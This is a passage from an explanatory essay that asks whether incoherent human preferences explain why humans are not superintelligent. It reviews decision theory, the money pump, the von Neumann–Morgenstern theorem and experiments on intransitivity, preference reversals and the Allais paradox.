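# Whether human preferences are incoherent, and whether that explains why humans are not superintelligent

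## The argument and the concepts it rests on

In decision theory, a person's preferences are coherent if one consistent ranking of outcomes can account for all of that person's choices, and incoherent otherwise. Someone who chooses tea over coffee, coffee over water, and water over tea has incoherent preferences, because any ranking of the three drinks contradicts at least one of those choices. Psychologists and economists have documented this and related patterns of choice for decades.

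People who discuss artificial intelligence (AI) have connected this old topic to the limits of human intelligence. One view is that humans are not superintelligent because their decisions do not serve any single aim. Hunger, fear, anger and habit keep overriding deliberate plans and conflict with one another, so some of what a person does one day undoes what they did the day before. A rival view is that goals explain the actions of high achievers, such as the founders of the largest companies, better than emotions do.

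### The argument and the counterclaim

The argument has no canonical text. People make it in pieces, in forum threads and blog posts, and many of those who supply one piece reject another. Assembled, it has four premises, the last of which is also its conclusion:

1. Human decisions contain overrides (drives, emotions and habits that determine what a person does against that person's considered aims), and these overrides contradict one another.
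2. No model of an agent that pursues one goal with a utility function, a scoring of outcomes by how far the agent favours them, fits a decision-maker of this kind.
3. Very high capability requires the pursuit of one goal with a utility function.
4. Incoherence therefore explains why humans are not superintelligent.

Several writers defend premise 1. In the forum thread *Understanding differences between humans and intelligence-in-general to build safe AGI*, a commenter describes humans as "not coherent agents with goals" who just do things, sometimes at random and sometimes by routine. The AI researcher Sohl-Dickstein (2023) calls humans seemingly the smartest creatures on the planet but also "total hot messes", who pursue inconsistent goals and constantly sabotage themselves. He takes this as a reason to doubt that intelligence and coherence go together, though the argument depends on that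 link. In *Could utility functions be for narrow AI only*, the forum user chaosmage (2017) similarly argues that humans have no utility function and make very incoherent decisions, yet are the most intelligent organisms on Earth, and that less intelligent organisms fit utility functions better.

*Contra "Strong Coherence"*, another forum post, states premise 2 most clearly. It defines a strongly coherent system as one that always picks roughly the action that maximises the expected value of a single fixed utility function over states of the world. It claims that nobody can predict the behaviour of humans or other animals well by assuming they are strongly coherent.

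Premise 3 comes from an argument about AI that *Superintelligence isn’t Approximated by a Rational Agent* lays out in order to dispute. In that argument, agents without coherent preferences are vulnerable to dominated strategies, which are courses of action that leave the agent worse off than another available course would. Superintelligent agents are unlikely to follow such strategies, so they will have coherent preferences, or something close to them. By chaosmage's account, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky gave much the same argument in a talk: incoherent decisions are foolish, a general AI should not behave foolishly, and making coherent decisions is the same thing as having a utility function. Of these claims, chaosmage objects only to the second, and thinks that a good deal of human success came from fool's errands that happened to work out. The mathematician Levine (2026), in *Math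 for AI Safety*, offers a more modest version, in which competition may over time select for agents that a utility function describes well, even if nobody designed them that way.

Premise 2 is about how people behave, while premise 3 is closer to a standard. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) separates the two theses. The descriptive thesis is that human behaviour approximately maximises the satisfaction of preferences, which a utility function can represent. The normative thesis is that rational agency consists in maximising expected utility. Someone who makes the argument rejects the descriptive thesis and relies on something close to the normative one, which is consistent because a standard can be correct even if nobody meets it.

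Premise 4 does not follow from the other three. Together, they imply that humans currently lack something that very high capability requires, but humans may lack other requirements too. If a car has an empty tank and a broken gearbox, the empty tank is a poor explanation of why it can't win a race, because it still couldn't win with a full tank. Premise 4 requires the further claim that incoherence is the obstacle that matters, and that claim needs its own evidence.

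The counterclaim is that the pursuit of goals explains very large achievements, such as building a giant company, better than emotional reactions do. Such a company takes years of decisions that have to fit together, about whom to hire, what to sell, when to borrow and which offers to refuse. A founder whose boredom or temper kept overruling the plan would presumably not succeed. If the counterclaim is right, it counts against premises 1 and 2, at least for some people and for the part of their lives they spent on the company. It does not count against premise 3, and might even support it, since it implies that the highest achievers come closest to pursuing a goal consistently.

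### Preferences and the money pump

A preference here is a disposition to choose one option over another. Someone who reliably takes the stairs when there is a lift prefers the stairs, whether or not they enjoy the climb. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that the agent always chooses the option with the higher number. When outcomes are uncertain, the agent chooses the option with the higher expected number, which is the average weighted by probability. Utility is therefore neither pleasure nor money, though either may affect it. Preferences are coherent when a utility function can represent them.

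The best-known of these conditions rules out cycles, and the money pump is the usual illustration of why cycles matter. Suppose an agent prefers a pen to a mug, a notebook to a pen, and a mug to a notebook, each time strongly enough to pay one cent for the exchange. It starts with the mug. A trader offers it the pen for the mug and one cent, then the notebook for the pen and one cent, then the original mug for the notebook and one cent. The agent accepts each offer. It ends up with the same mug and three cents less, although it wanted every trade, and it loses another three cents each time the trader repeats the offers.

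No utility function can represent these preferences, because it would have to give the pen a higher number than the mug, the notebook a higher number than the pen, and the mug a higher number than the notebook. The mug's number would then have to be higher than itself. How far such examples apply to real agents is disputed, and Bales argues in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation* that the case for treating advanced AI as maximising expected utility fails.

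### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

Preferences without cycles are enough to rank a few outcomes that are certain. Most choices involve risk, and the standard result for those is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. It concerns lotteries, which assign probabilities to a finite set of outcomes. Levine gives four axioms, or conditions, that an agent's preferences between lotteries may satisfy.

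An agent's preferences are complete if, for any two lotteries, it prefers one or regards them as equally good. A student has incomplete preferences if she can't rank a career in music against a career in surgery, and still can't after someone adds a small bonus to the surgeon's pay. If she had regarded the two careers as equally good, the bonus would have made her prefer surgery. Preferences are transitive if an agent that likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, also likes A at least as much as C. The preferences in the example of the mug, pen and notebook violate this condition.

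Continuity rules out abrupt reversals of preference when probabilities change slightly. If A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C must be exactly as good as B. Independence requires that an agent's preference between two lotteries stay the same when both are mixed with the same third lottery in the same proportion. For example, a person who prefers tea to coffee should also prefer "tea on heads, water on tails" to "coffee on heads, water on tails", because the two gambles differ only when the coin lands heads.

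If an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms, then there is a function u from outcomes to numbers such that, for any lotteries L and M,

the agent likes L at least as much as M exactly when Σ L(ω)u(ω) ≥ Σ M(ω)u(ω),

where ω runs over the outcomes, L(ω) is the probability that L gives to ω, and M(ω) is the probability that M gives to it. Each sum is an expected utility.

One can find an agent's utilities by asking it to choose between outcomes and gambles. Suppose it prefers a week by the sea to a week at home, and a week at home to a week in hospital. The sea, as the best outcome, is assigned a utility of 1, and the hospital, as the worst, 0. Continuity guarantees that the agent finds some gamble between the sea and the hospital exactly as good as staying at home. If that gamble offers a 90% chance of the sea and a 10% chance of the hospital, the week at home has a utility of 0.9. A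 coin toss between the sea and home then has an expected utility of 0.95, while a 96% chance of the sea with a 4% chance of the hospital has 0.96, so an agent that satisfies the axioms must choose the second gamble.

The function is unique up to its scale and zero point, so replacing u with au + b, for any b and any positive a, leaves every choice the same. The numbers 20, 110 and 120 would serve for hospital, home and sea as well as 0, 0.9 and 1. Celsius and Fahrenheit differ in the same way, with different zeros and different-sized degrees. These numbers cannot show that one outcome is twice as good as another, but they can be used to compare the gaps between outcomes. On both scales, the step from hospital to home is nine times as large as the step from home to sea.

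### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem applies only to agents whose preferences satisfy the axioms, and whether any human is such an agent is an empirical question. Not every violation is an obvious mistake. An anonymous commenter under the post by chaosmage names two decision rules that break the axioms. Neither rule necessarily makes anyone trade in circles. The first judges each option by its outcome at the worst 5% mark, a measure known in finance as value at risk. The second optimises for one characteristic and uses another only to break ties. This violates continuity, because no improvement in the second characteristic can make up for even the smallest loss in the first.

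The theorem also does not prove that the agent contains a utility function or computes one. In Levine's wording, the preferences behave "as if" they were maximising an expectation. In the discussion under the 2017 post, a user named Lumifer argues that the function exists "somewhere in the rather vast space of mathematical functions", but that it does not follow that the agent has it, knows it or can calculate it. Another user, TheAncientGeek, gives the example of a chess program. From outside, it looks like a general problem-solver that somebody has given the goal of winning at chess, but it may be special-purpose code that can do nothing else and has no separate part that holds the goal. Both descriptions predict the same moves until something breaks, after which their predictions differ.

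This matters for premise 2, because it is easy to mistake a fact about brains for a fact about preferences. Even if an anatomist could show that the human brain holds competing drives and nothing that resembles a utility function, premise 2 would still be open, since those drives might produce choices that satisfy all four axioms. The pattern of choices would settle the matter, but someone who accepts premise 2 may mean either that no utility function fits those choices or only that no simple one would help to predict what people do. The forum post *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful* grants that an "insanely complex utility function" could in principle model a person's preferences, and asks whether such a model is of any use.

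### Many goals are not a contradiction

A person who wants many things can still be coherent, although the phrase "one goal" in premises 2 and 3 can suggest otherwise. The user Oscar_Cunningham answered chaosmage on this point with the example of an agent that buys ten pieces of fruit at a market. The agent's utility is the square root of the number of oranges plus the square root of the number of apples.

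| Oranges | Apples | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 7 | 3 | 4.38 |
| 6 | 4 | 4.45 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |

The agent prefers five of each fruit (4.47) to ten of one kind (3.16) because the square root rises more slowly as the number grows. With five oranges and four apples in the basket, a sixth orange would add 0.21 and a fifth apple 0.24, so the agent takes the apple. It follows the same function throughout, though an observer who saw it pick an orange, then an apple, then another orange might think it fickle.

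The same holds for someone who wants a career, a family, enough sleep and the good opinion of the neighbours, and who gives more time to whichever of these they have recently neglected. This person has several goals, but a single utility function may still describe their choices. Their preferences are incoherent only if their trade-offs are inconsistent, for example if they give up an hour of sleep for an hour of work and then pay to get the hour of sleep back, although nothing has changed.

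### Overrides and the pursuit of goals

An override is an emotion, drive or habit that makes a person act against the aim they would state on reflection. The standard example is a dieter who eats cake. The definition doesn't require overrides to conflict with one another, so an override need not produce incoherence in the technical sense. Someone who says they want to lose weight but always buys cake when it costs five dollars or less has a consistent preference for cake, even though their choices contradict what they say.

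Premise 1 needs something stronger, a contradictory override, which makes people undo their own earlier choices, or pay to reverse them, when no change in information or circumstances explains it. Suppose a nervous traveller cancels a flight out of fear and loses the deposit. The next morning, calm again, the traveller pays to rebook the same flight, then cancels again that evening when the fear returns. This is like the money pump, except that the traveller alternates between two moods instead of cycling through three goods. If a storm warning had prompted the cancellation and a better forecast the new booking, the choices would not be contradictory, because the traveller would be responding to new information. Premise 1 is hard to test largely because it is difficult to tell these cases apart from outside.

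Goal pursuit means choosing actions because one expects them to bring about an outcome one represents to oneself, and changing the actions when they stop doing so. The second condition rules out a thermostat. Levine imagines connecting a thermostat's output to an air conditioner instead of a heater. When the temperature drops, the thermostat turns on the air conditioner, and the room gets colder still. The thermostat kept the room warm only as long as the machinery around it stayed the same, whereas a person in the room would notice the cold and unplug the air conditioner.

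Goal-directed systems range from thermostats to perfect maximisers, but no physical system can be a perfect maximiser, because exact maximisation takes more computation than any physical system can perform. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, uses the term "pseudo-agents" for things that push toward goals without maximising a utility function. Every goal-directed thing that exists is therefore a pseudo-agent, including humans. Read strictly, premise 3 would make superintelligence impossible for anything physical, so its defenders must mean that very high capability requires a close approximation to a utility maximiser. Premise 2 must then mean that humans are too far from being one, but how far is too far is a question of degree that theorems about perfect agents can't settle.

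Coherence and goal pursuit can also occur separately. A simple function describes the choices of a bacterium that always swims toward higher concentrations of sugar, but the bacterium presumably doesn't represent any outcome. A general may plan a campaign carefully yet have circular preferences about wine.

### Capability, effectiveness and superintelligence

Raw capability is how well an agent can learn, predict and plan, whatever it uses these abilities for. Bostrom (2012) uses "intelligence" in a similar sense in *The Superintelligent Will*, to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. He distinguishes intelligence from an agent's final goals, and holds that how intelligent an agent is places almost no limit, in principle, on what it ultimately wants.

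Bostrom also treats intelligence as compatible with some quite severe oddities of preference. One of his examples comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except that he does not care at all about those that fall on a future Tuesday. On Monday this man would rather have agony on Tuesday than a slight pain on Wednesday, but on Tuesday he minds the agony as anybody would. He would therefore pay on Monday to move the pain to Tuesday and pay again on Tuesday to move it back. Bostrom thinks this man could still have great intelligence, and that an agent could even be superintelligent without being fully instrumentally rational in every domain. If that is a fair use of those words, premise 3 is not true by definition, and someone who asserts it has to show that incoherence limits capability.

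Effectiveness is the degree to which an agent achieves its goals. Clever people are often not very effective. *Humans are not automatically strategic*, a post by Anna Salamon, opens with another forum user's complaint that most otherwise smart people spend their time on half-productive things while far better opportunities are available. His example is an aspiring comedian who wants nothing else in life and prepares by watching reruns of an old *Garfield* cartoon. A later post, *Humans are not automatically strategic inner work edition*, gives the example of a person who wants to learn Chinese and downloads a language app. Salamon argues that people act from habit, impulse or convenience, or remember a goal and pick an action that "feels associated" with it.

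Overrides seem harmful in these cases, but the harm is to people's effectiveness. The comedian may learn as quickly as anyone alive. He may not even be acting on emotion, since he could simply have failed to ask what would work. The founders of giant companies are likewise direct evidence about effectiveness and only indirect evidence about raw capability.

Superintelligence means an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human performance in nearly every domain. *What good superintelligent AI* (2025) calls defining the word "fraught", partly because there is no agreed definition of human intelligence, and instead uses a list of human competences that starts with complex goal-seeking behaviour. If intelligence includes goal-seeking, an agent that cannot stick to a goal is less intelligent by definition, and premise 3 gets some of its support from the wording. Under the "nearly every domain"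 standard, goal-seeking is one ability among many, and a person who doubled their self-command might still fall short in memory, speed of calculation and the number of fields they have mastered.

### Three separate questions

The argument treats three questions as one, though they can have different answers. The first is whether humans are incoherent. The answer depends on the pattern of their choices, and may vary with the person, the kind of choice and the condition tested. A finding that people violate independence when they gamble is little evidence of whether their preferences are also cyclic.

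How much a person loses through incoherent preferences depends on how often they face situations where the inconsistency can hurt them, on the stakes, and on whether they notice and stop. The nervous traveller loses a deposit every day, but someone with cyclical preferences among three wallpapers may lose nothing, because they may never meet a trader who offers the wallpapers in the right order.

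Premise 4 is that incoherence is what separates humans from superintelligence. Incoherence could greatly limit what humans achieve without this being true. Suppose someone removed every contradictory override from a person but left their memory, speed of thought and lifespan unchanged. That person would finish more projects and waste less money, perhaps much less. For premise 4 to be true, they would also have to outperform the best human specialists by a wide margin in nearly every field.

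## How inconsistent human choices are

Premise 1 requires that people's choices conflict with one another, and experimenters have looked for such conflicts since the 1950s. Some are random noise, in which a person answers the same question differently on different occasions, with no tendency in either direction. Others are systematic violations, which break one of the axioms in a predictable direction. A systematic violation is a stable contradiction if the same person repeats it whenever the same questions come up. Someone who has a utility function but applies it carelessly would produce noise, but no utility function can represent a stable contradiction.

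### Cycles

The best-known search for preference cycles is *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), by the psychologist Amos Tversky. He designed five gambles in which the prize falls slightly as the chance of winning rises.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
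| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Tversky showed the chance of winning each gamble as a black sector on a disc, without numbers, so the odds of neighbouring gambles looked similar, while their prizes clearly differed. He expected some people to choose the larger prize when comparing neighbours, but to notice e's better odds when comparing it with a. They would then prefer a to b, b to c, c to d, and d to e, but e to a.

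Tversky screened 18 Harvard undergraduates and kept the eight who showed signs of this pattern. Over five weekly sessions, each chose 20 times between every pair of gambles. One student chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but a over e only 15%. Tversky counted a gamble as preferred if the student chose it more than half the time. By that standard, six of the eight had cyclic preferences, and the cycles were statistically significant for five of them. Afterwards, one student described his rule quite accurately but said he didn't think it would lead to cycles. All the students were almost certain their preferences were transitive.

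Tversky wanted to know whether an experimenter could produce cycles and did not claim to measure how common they are. When he gave a short version of the task to 36 other students, 13 showed the pattern with these gambles, but only six did when he widened the gaps between the odds.

The standard of "more than half the time" can make a person's preferences look cyclic even when her ranking is transitive every day. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) illustrates this with an adviser who meets a student three times a week. Each time she chooses between two meeting places, and she always picks the one closer to where she has just taught. On Mondays her ranking is alumni centre, library, coffee shop. On Wednesdays it is library, coffee shop, alumni centre, and on Fridays it is coffee shop, alumni centre, library. Two times in three, she therefore chooses the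 alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, so her majority choices form a cycle.

Regenwetter and his co-authors therefore test something else. If a person has some transitive ranking at every moment, though perhaps a different one each time, then for any three options x, y and z the frequencies of choice must satisfy

P(x over y) + P(y over z) − P(x over z) ≤ 1.

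The adviser's sum is 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, which the inequality allows. Someone who chooses x over y 90% of the time, y over z 90% of the time, and x over z 70% of the time violates the inequality, because the sum is 1.1, even though these majorities contain no cycle. If this person had a transitive ranking on every occasion, they would rank x above y and y above z at least 80% of the time, and so would choose x over z at least that often.

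Six of Tversky's eight students broke the inequality, but chance could plausibly explain the violations of all but one. Regenwetter and colleagues also applied the test to 107 data sets that pooled answers across people, and found significant violations in four, about as many as chance alone would produce. They then repeated Tversky's experiment with 18 unscreened students, adding two new sets of gambles. Each student made 818 choices, and one broke the inequality significantly, in two of the three sets. The test is reasonably sensitive, since it detected about 77% of true violations in simulations. Among the individual records they reanalysed, a study of birds had the most violations, with four of 12 birds failing the test.

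Not everyone accepts this verdict. A 2005 Bayesian reanalysis by Myung, Karabatsos and Iverson supported Tversky, though Regenwetter and his co-authors object that it left out the kind of model they favour. Ranyard and Taylor review six replications of the gambling task in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*. They report that the early ones supported Tversky, but that more recent research has cast doubt on the evidence. They propose that people compare gambles one feature at a time, which can produce transitive or intransitive preferences, depending on how they weigh the differences.

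The reanalysis is also weaker evidence for human coherence than it may seem. The adviser changed her ranking because her location had changed, but a student who sees the same two gambles in the same room has no such reason to change his. If he would pay a cent to swap one for the other and later a cent to swap back, he loses money much as the nervous traveller does. Regenwetter and his co-authors have evidence against cyclic preferences at any single moment, but people may still change their minds for no reason from one moment to the next. Doing so with Tversky's gambles would cost them little, because the average payouts of neighbouring gambles differ by only 6 to 12 cents.

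### Preference reversals

An agent with a utility function that prefers one bet to another should also demand a higher price for it. The psychologists Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, found an easy way to make people break this rule. One of their pairs of bets consisted of

- a safe bet, with a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1;
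- a long shot, with a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

The two bets are worth almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94. In the first experiment, 173 students chose between the bets in several such pairs. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each. Of the students, 127 (73%) put a higher price on the long shot every time they had chosen the safe bet. Most students never did the opposite, which would be choosing the long shot and then putting a higher price on the safe bet.

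Students chose the safe bet but priced the long shot higher in 42.5% of cases, and did the opposite in 3.1%. Carelessness would not produce such a lopsided result. Lichtenstein and Slovic modeled what would happen if each student had one true preference and sometimes misreported it when choosing or pricing. The version of the model that best fits their data predicts equal numbers of both kinds of reversal.

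The students in that experiment only imagined the bets. In a later one, 14 students played for real money after long individual instructions and repeated chances to reconsider. Six of them always reversed their preference when they had chosen the safe bet, and five sometimes did. Lichtenstein and Slovic report in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* that the effect also appeared among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino, even for bets that lose money on average.

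The economists Grether and Plott doubted these findings. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), they reported experiments "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". They expected stronger incentives and tighter controls to remove or at least shrink the effect. It persisted, and many later experimenters have replicated it.

Lichtenstein and Slovic attribute the reversals to a difference between how people price bets and how they choose between them. When people price a bet, they start from the prize and adjust downwards, usually by too little, so they overprice long shots. When they choose between two bets, they have no such starting point and pay more attention to the odds. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The causes of preference reversal*, likewise concluded that the main cause is that people overprice long shots,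 and that intransitive preferences cannot adequately explain the effect.

The clearest evidence for this comes from *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?* (Loomes and Pogrebna, 2017). Each of 184 people chose eight times between a safe bet, with an 80% chance of £12, and a long shot, with a 25% chance of £50. The study also measured how much each person valued each bet in two ways. In the first, the person chose repeatedly between the bet and various certain sums of money, and the bet's value was the sum at which they would pick either equally often. In the second, the person stated the bet's value with a slider, four times for each bet.

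When Loomes and Pogrebna took the values from repeated choices, only 13 of 184 people contradicted their direct choices between the bets. When they took the values from the slider, 118 people did, all but one by overvaluing the long shot. Eighty-five people valued the long shot at more than £12, the most the safe bet could pay, yet chose the safe bet all eight times. On average, people valued the long shot at £18.32 with the slider and £6.55 from repeated choices.

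These people's choices were fairly coherent with each other but contradicted the prices they gave, and no single utility function fits both. Choosing and pricing seem to draw on different mental processes.

### The Allais paradox

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais proposed two questions about prizes of very large sums in francs. One can picture the odds as drawing one ball from a bag of 100 numbered balls.

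| Ball drawn | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 million | nothing | 100 million | nothing |
| 2 to 11 | 100 million | 500 million | 100 million | 500 million |
| 12 to 100 | 100 million | 100 million | nothing | nothing |

People choose first between A and B, then between C and D. Many choose A because it makes them rich for certain, then D because its prize is far larger and a 10% chance feels much like an 11% chance.

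This pair of answers violates independence, the axiom about mixing in a third lottery. If the ball is one of the first 11, A pays the same as C, and B pays the same as D. The other 89 balls pay 100 million under both A and B, and nothing under both C and D, so they are no reason to choose differently in the two questions.

The conflict also shows in the algebra. Write u for utility, with the zero point set so that u(0) = 0. Someone who prefers A to B has

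u(100) > 0.10 u(500) + 0.89 u(100), and therefore 0.11 u(100) > 0.10 u(500).

Someone who prefers D to C has 0.10 u(500) > 0.11 u(100). Both inequalities cannot hold, whatever numbers u assigns.

People who give these answers are not necessarily making a mistake. Mongin (2017) notes that since the late 1970s decision theorists have mostly used the Allais paradox as an empirical refutation of expected utility theory, and of the independence axiom in particular. Allais also had a normative argument, which Mongin reconstructs from Allais's scattered writings.

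*On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox* (Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko, 2022) collected data from 81 experiments in 29 studies and called the paradox a fragile finding. People are more likely to choose A and D when the prizes are huge and imaginary, when the middle prize is close to the top one, and when the experimenter describes the options as plain lists of probabilities. In a 1989 experiment by Conlisk with imaginary prizes of millions of dollars, 44% of people chose A and D, while 7% chose B and C. In a Dutch laboratory experiment with small real prizes, only six of 74 students chose either combination.

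The pattern reverses in some designs. In Allais's version, ten of the 11 balls that matter win the top prize and one wins nothing. When experimenters divide these chances more evenly, more people choose B and C than A and D. In four versions from a 2016 study by Baillon and colleagues, 39% to 56% of people chose B and C, and 3% to 6% chose A and D. Choosing B and C also violates independence, so these results are evidence against any single account of how people break the axiom, but do little to show that people obey it.

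In the experiments that Blavatskyy and colleagues tabulate, the share of people whose two answers fit expected utility ranged from under a third to about 95%. Someone who tossed a coin for each answer would fit expected utility half the time, so the 50% in Conlisk's experiment is not evidence of consistency.

### How noise can imitate a violation

Allais also described a related pattern, the common-ratio effect. Suppose a person chooses between £30 for certain and an 80% chance of £45, and then between a 25% chance of £30 and a 20% chance of £45. The second question offers the same prizes with both chances divided by four, so an agent that maximises expected utility must choose £30 both times or £45 both times. But people often take the certain £30 in the first question and the chance of £45 in the second. Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann (2022), in *How common is the common-ratio effect?*,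 examined 14,909 observations from 143 experimental designs and again found that the effect depends heavily on how experimenters set up the questions.

Noise alone can produce this pattern. Suppose someone's utility function favours the certain £30, but random error affects each choice. Dividing the chances by four also divides the gap in expected utility by four, while the error stays the same size. This person might choose the £30 option 85% of the time in the first question but only 60% of the time in the second. If the errors are independent, 34% of their pairs of answers will show the common-ratio effect (0.85 × 0.40) and 9% will show its opposite (0.15 × 0.60), even though their underlying preferences satisfy the independence axiom.

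For this reason McGranaghan and colleagues argued in 2024 that experimenters should compare people's valuations of the bets instead of their choices. When they did this, they found no systematic common-ratio effect. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, reply that comparing valuations is also unreliable, because under common models of random choice a wide range of valuations is consistent with expected utility. They propose counting a violation only when people choose £30 more than half the time in one question and less than half the time in the other. By this test, the imaginary person above does not violate expected utility, because 85% and 60% are both more than half.

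On this stricter standard, 41% of the 143 designs still show the common-ratio effect, down from 78% on the looser standard, and 7% show the reverse. In the data from McGranaghan and colleagues, the effect and its reverse are equally common under the strict test, at 10% each. Echenique and Tserenjigmid attribute the difference largely to the choice of questions, since experimenters have traditionally used sums and odds that bring the effect out. The 41% is a share of experimental designs, not the share of people or decisions that violate independence.

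### A test for ordinary purchases

People rarely choose between lotteries in daily life, so economists also test whether people shop consistently. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when another costs no more, the first is revealed preferred to the second. Suppose a shopper buys apples and bread on two occasions, at different prices. Basket X holds four apples and two loaves, and basket Y holds two apples and four loaves.

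| Price of an apple | Price of a loaf | Cost of X | Cost of Y | Basket bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 10 | 8 | X |
| 1 | 2 | 8 | 10 | Y |

On the first occasion the shopper paid 10 for X when Y cost 8. If more food is always better, X must have a higher utility than Y, because the shopper could have bought Y and spent the remaining 2 on extra food. By the same reasoning, the second purchase implies that Y has a higher utility than X. The shopper bought more of whichever good was more expensive, and no fixed utility function that favours more food over less is consistent with both purchases.

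Economists measure the size of such a conflict with an efficiency index. To ignore cases where the other basket was only slightly cheaper, they multiply the shopper's spending by a number e between 0 and 1, and count X as revealed preferred to Y only if Y cost no more than this reduced sum. On the first occasion this requires 10e ≥ 8, or e ≥ 0.8, and the second occasion gives the same condition. If e is below 0.8, neither basket is revealed preferred to the other, and the conflict disappears. The shopper's index is this threshold, 0.8, which means that a utility function can account for the purchases if we allow for a waste of 20% of the budget. A perfectly consistent shopper scores 1.

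A trader can use the same purchases to run a money pump. The trader buys Y at the first prices and X at the second, for 8 each, and sells the shopper X at the first prices and Y at the second, for 10 each. The trader keeps 4 of the 20 that the shopper spends, or 20%. Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, turned this share into an index and calculated it for households' recorded supermarket purchases. They found many violations, but most were too small to reject the hypothesis that the households were consistent.

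Such data can make people look either less or more consistent than they are. A household may buy differently because guests are coming or because the freezer is full, and the test would count this as a change of mind. But some combinations of prices and budgets make a conflict impossible. If the shopper had spent 10 in one week and 30 in the next, at similar prices, the first week's basket could not have been revealed preferred to the second's, however erratic the shopper was.

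### Whether people stand by their inconsistencies

Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed 11 of the 14 students who had played for real money and tried to talk them out of their reversals. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion. Three changed only after the interviewer led them through a money pump. Two refused to change anything and insisted their answers expressed how they felt about the bets.

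Lichtenstein and Slovic also released a transcript of one interview. The student had priced the long shot at 550 points and the safe bet at 400, but preferred to play the safe bet. Lichtenstein offered to sell him the long shot for 550 points, swap it for the safe bet, and buy the safe bet back for 401. The student agreed to each step, remarked partway through "I'm losing money", and saw that he would end up 149 points poorer with neither bet. He conceded that his answers were inconsistent but could not find one he wanted to change. He thought that pricing the long shot below 400 would misstate what it was worth to him, and he still expected to be happier playing the safe bet.

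Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, studied this more systematically. They gave subjects an incentive to report which axioms they wanted their decisions to satisfy, then had them choose between lotteries. When subjects broke an axiom they had endorsed, the researchers pointed out the conflict and let them reconsider. Many subjects wanted to follow the axioms and revised their choices to do so. Pointing out a conflict puts some pressure on subjects to resolve it, but they had endorsed the axioms before making their choices.

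So many violations are mistakes by the person's own standards. This supports the view that people have coherent aims and pursue them imperfectly, but it does not make their unaided choices coherent. Outside the laboratory, nobody points out the conflict, and people like the student in the transcript would have no settled answer even if somebody did.

### How much of each kind there is

Nearly everyone's choices are noisy. Only 16 of the 184 people in the slider experiment gave each of the two bets the same value all four times. For the typical person, the standard deviation of the four values (a measure of their spread) was £0.58 for the safe bet and £2.89 for the long shot, so answers varied more for the bet that was harder to evaluate.

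AI researchers who infer people's preferences from their behaviour often assume that people depart from the best choice only through random error. In the model they commonly use, the probability of choosing an option with expected utility U is proportional to exp(βU). When β is zero the person chooses at random, and as β grows the person picks the best option more reliably. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* objects that this leaves out the systematic ways in which people depart from the best choice. For example, random error around a single utility function cannot explain why preference reversals run so heavily in one direction.

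Systematic violations of independence are common in the laboratory, but their frequency and even their direction depend on the questions. Stable contradictions are the hardest kind to establish, since the experimenter must ask the same person the same questions many times. The evidence for stable cycles is thin, with one person in 18 showing them in the replication by Regenwetter and his co-authors. The evidence for conflicts between choosing and pricing is strong, with 85 of 184 people (46%) showing an extreme and repeated contradiction. Across the whole group, Loomes and Pogrebna found a rank correlation of 0.92 between the values people stated for two different long shots, where 1 would mean that both sets of values ranked the people in exactly the same order. The correlation between the stated value and the choice-based value of the same long shot was 0.17. People seem to price in a consistent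 way that differs from the consistent way they choose.

Experimenters design most of their questions to provoke contradictions, so none of these figures is an estimate of how often people contradict themselves in daily life. The supermarket data come closest to ordinary decisions, and the violations in them were mostly small.

The experiments refute the claim that one utility function fits everything a person chooses and says about value. They give much less support to premise 1, which attributes the conflicts to drives, emotions and habits. The students who overpriced long shots were presumably calm, and their comments suggest that they took shortcuts in handling numbers. Lichtenstein and Slovic think these shortcuts may save enough effort to be worth the errors. Premise 1 is more plausible when a person reverses a choice because a temptation has come close in time, which is a form of time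 inconsistency.

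## What overrides are and how they work

Whether a drive, emotion or habit makes a person incoherent depends on how it works. Some of these overrides only change which of a person's aims comes first for a while, which is not contradictory.

### Hunger, craving, fear and anger

In *Out of Control* (1996), the economist Loewenstein groups hunger, thirst, sexual desire, pain, drug craving, moods and emotions as "visceral factors". Each feels pleasant or, more often, unpleasant in itself, and also changes how much a person wants other things. For example, hunger and anger are both unpleasant, and hunger makes food more attractive while anger makes aggression more attractive.

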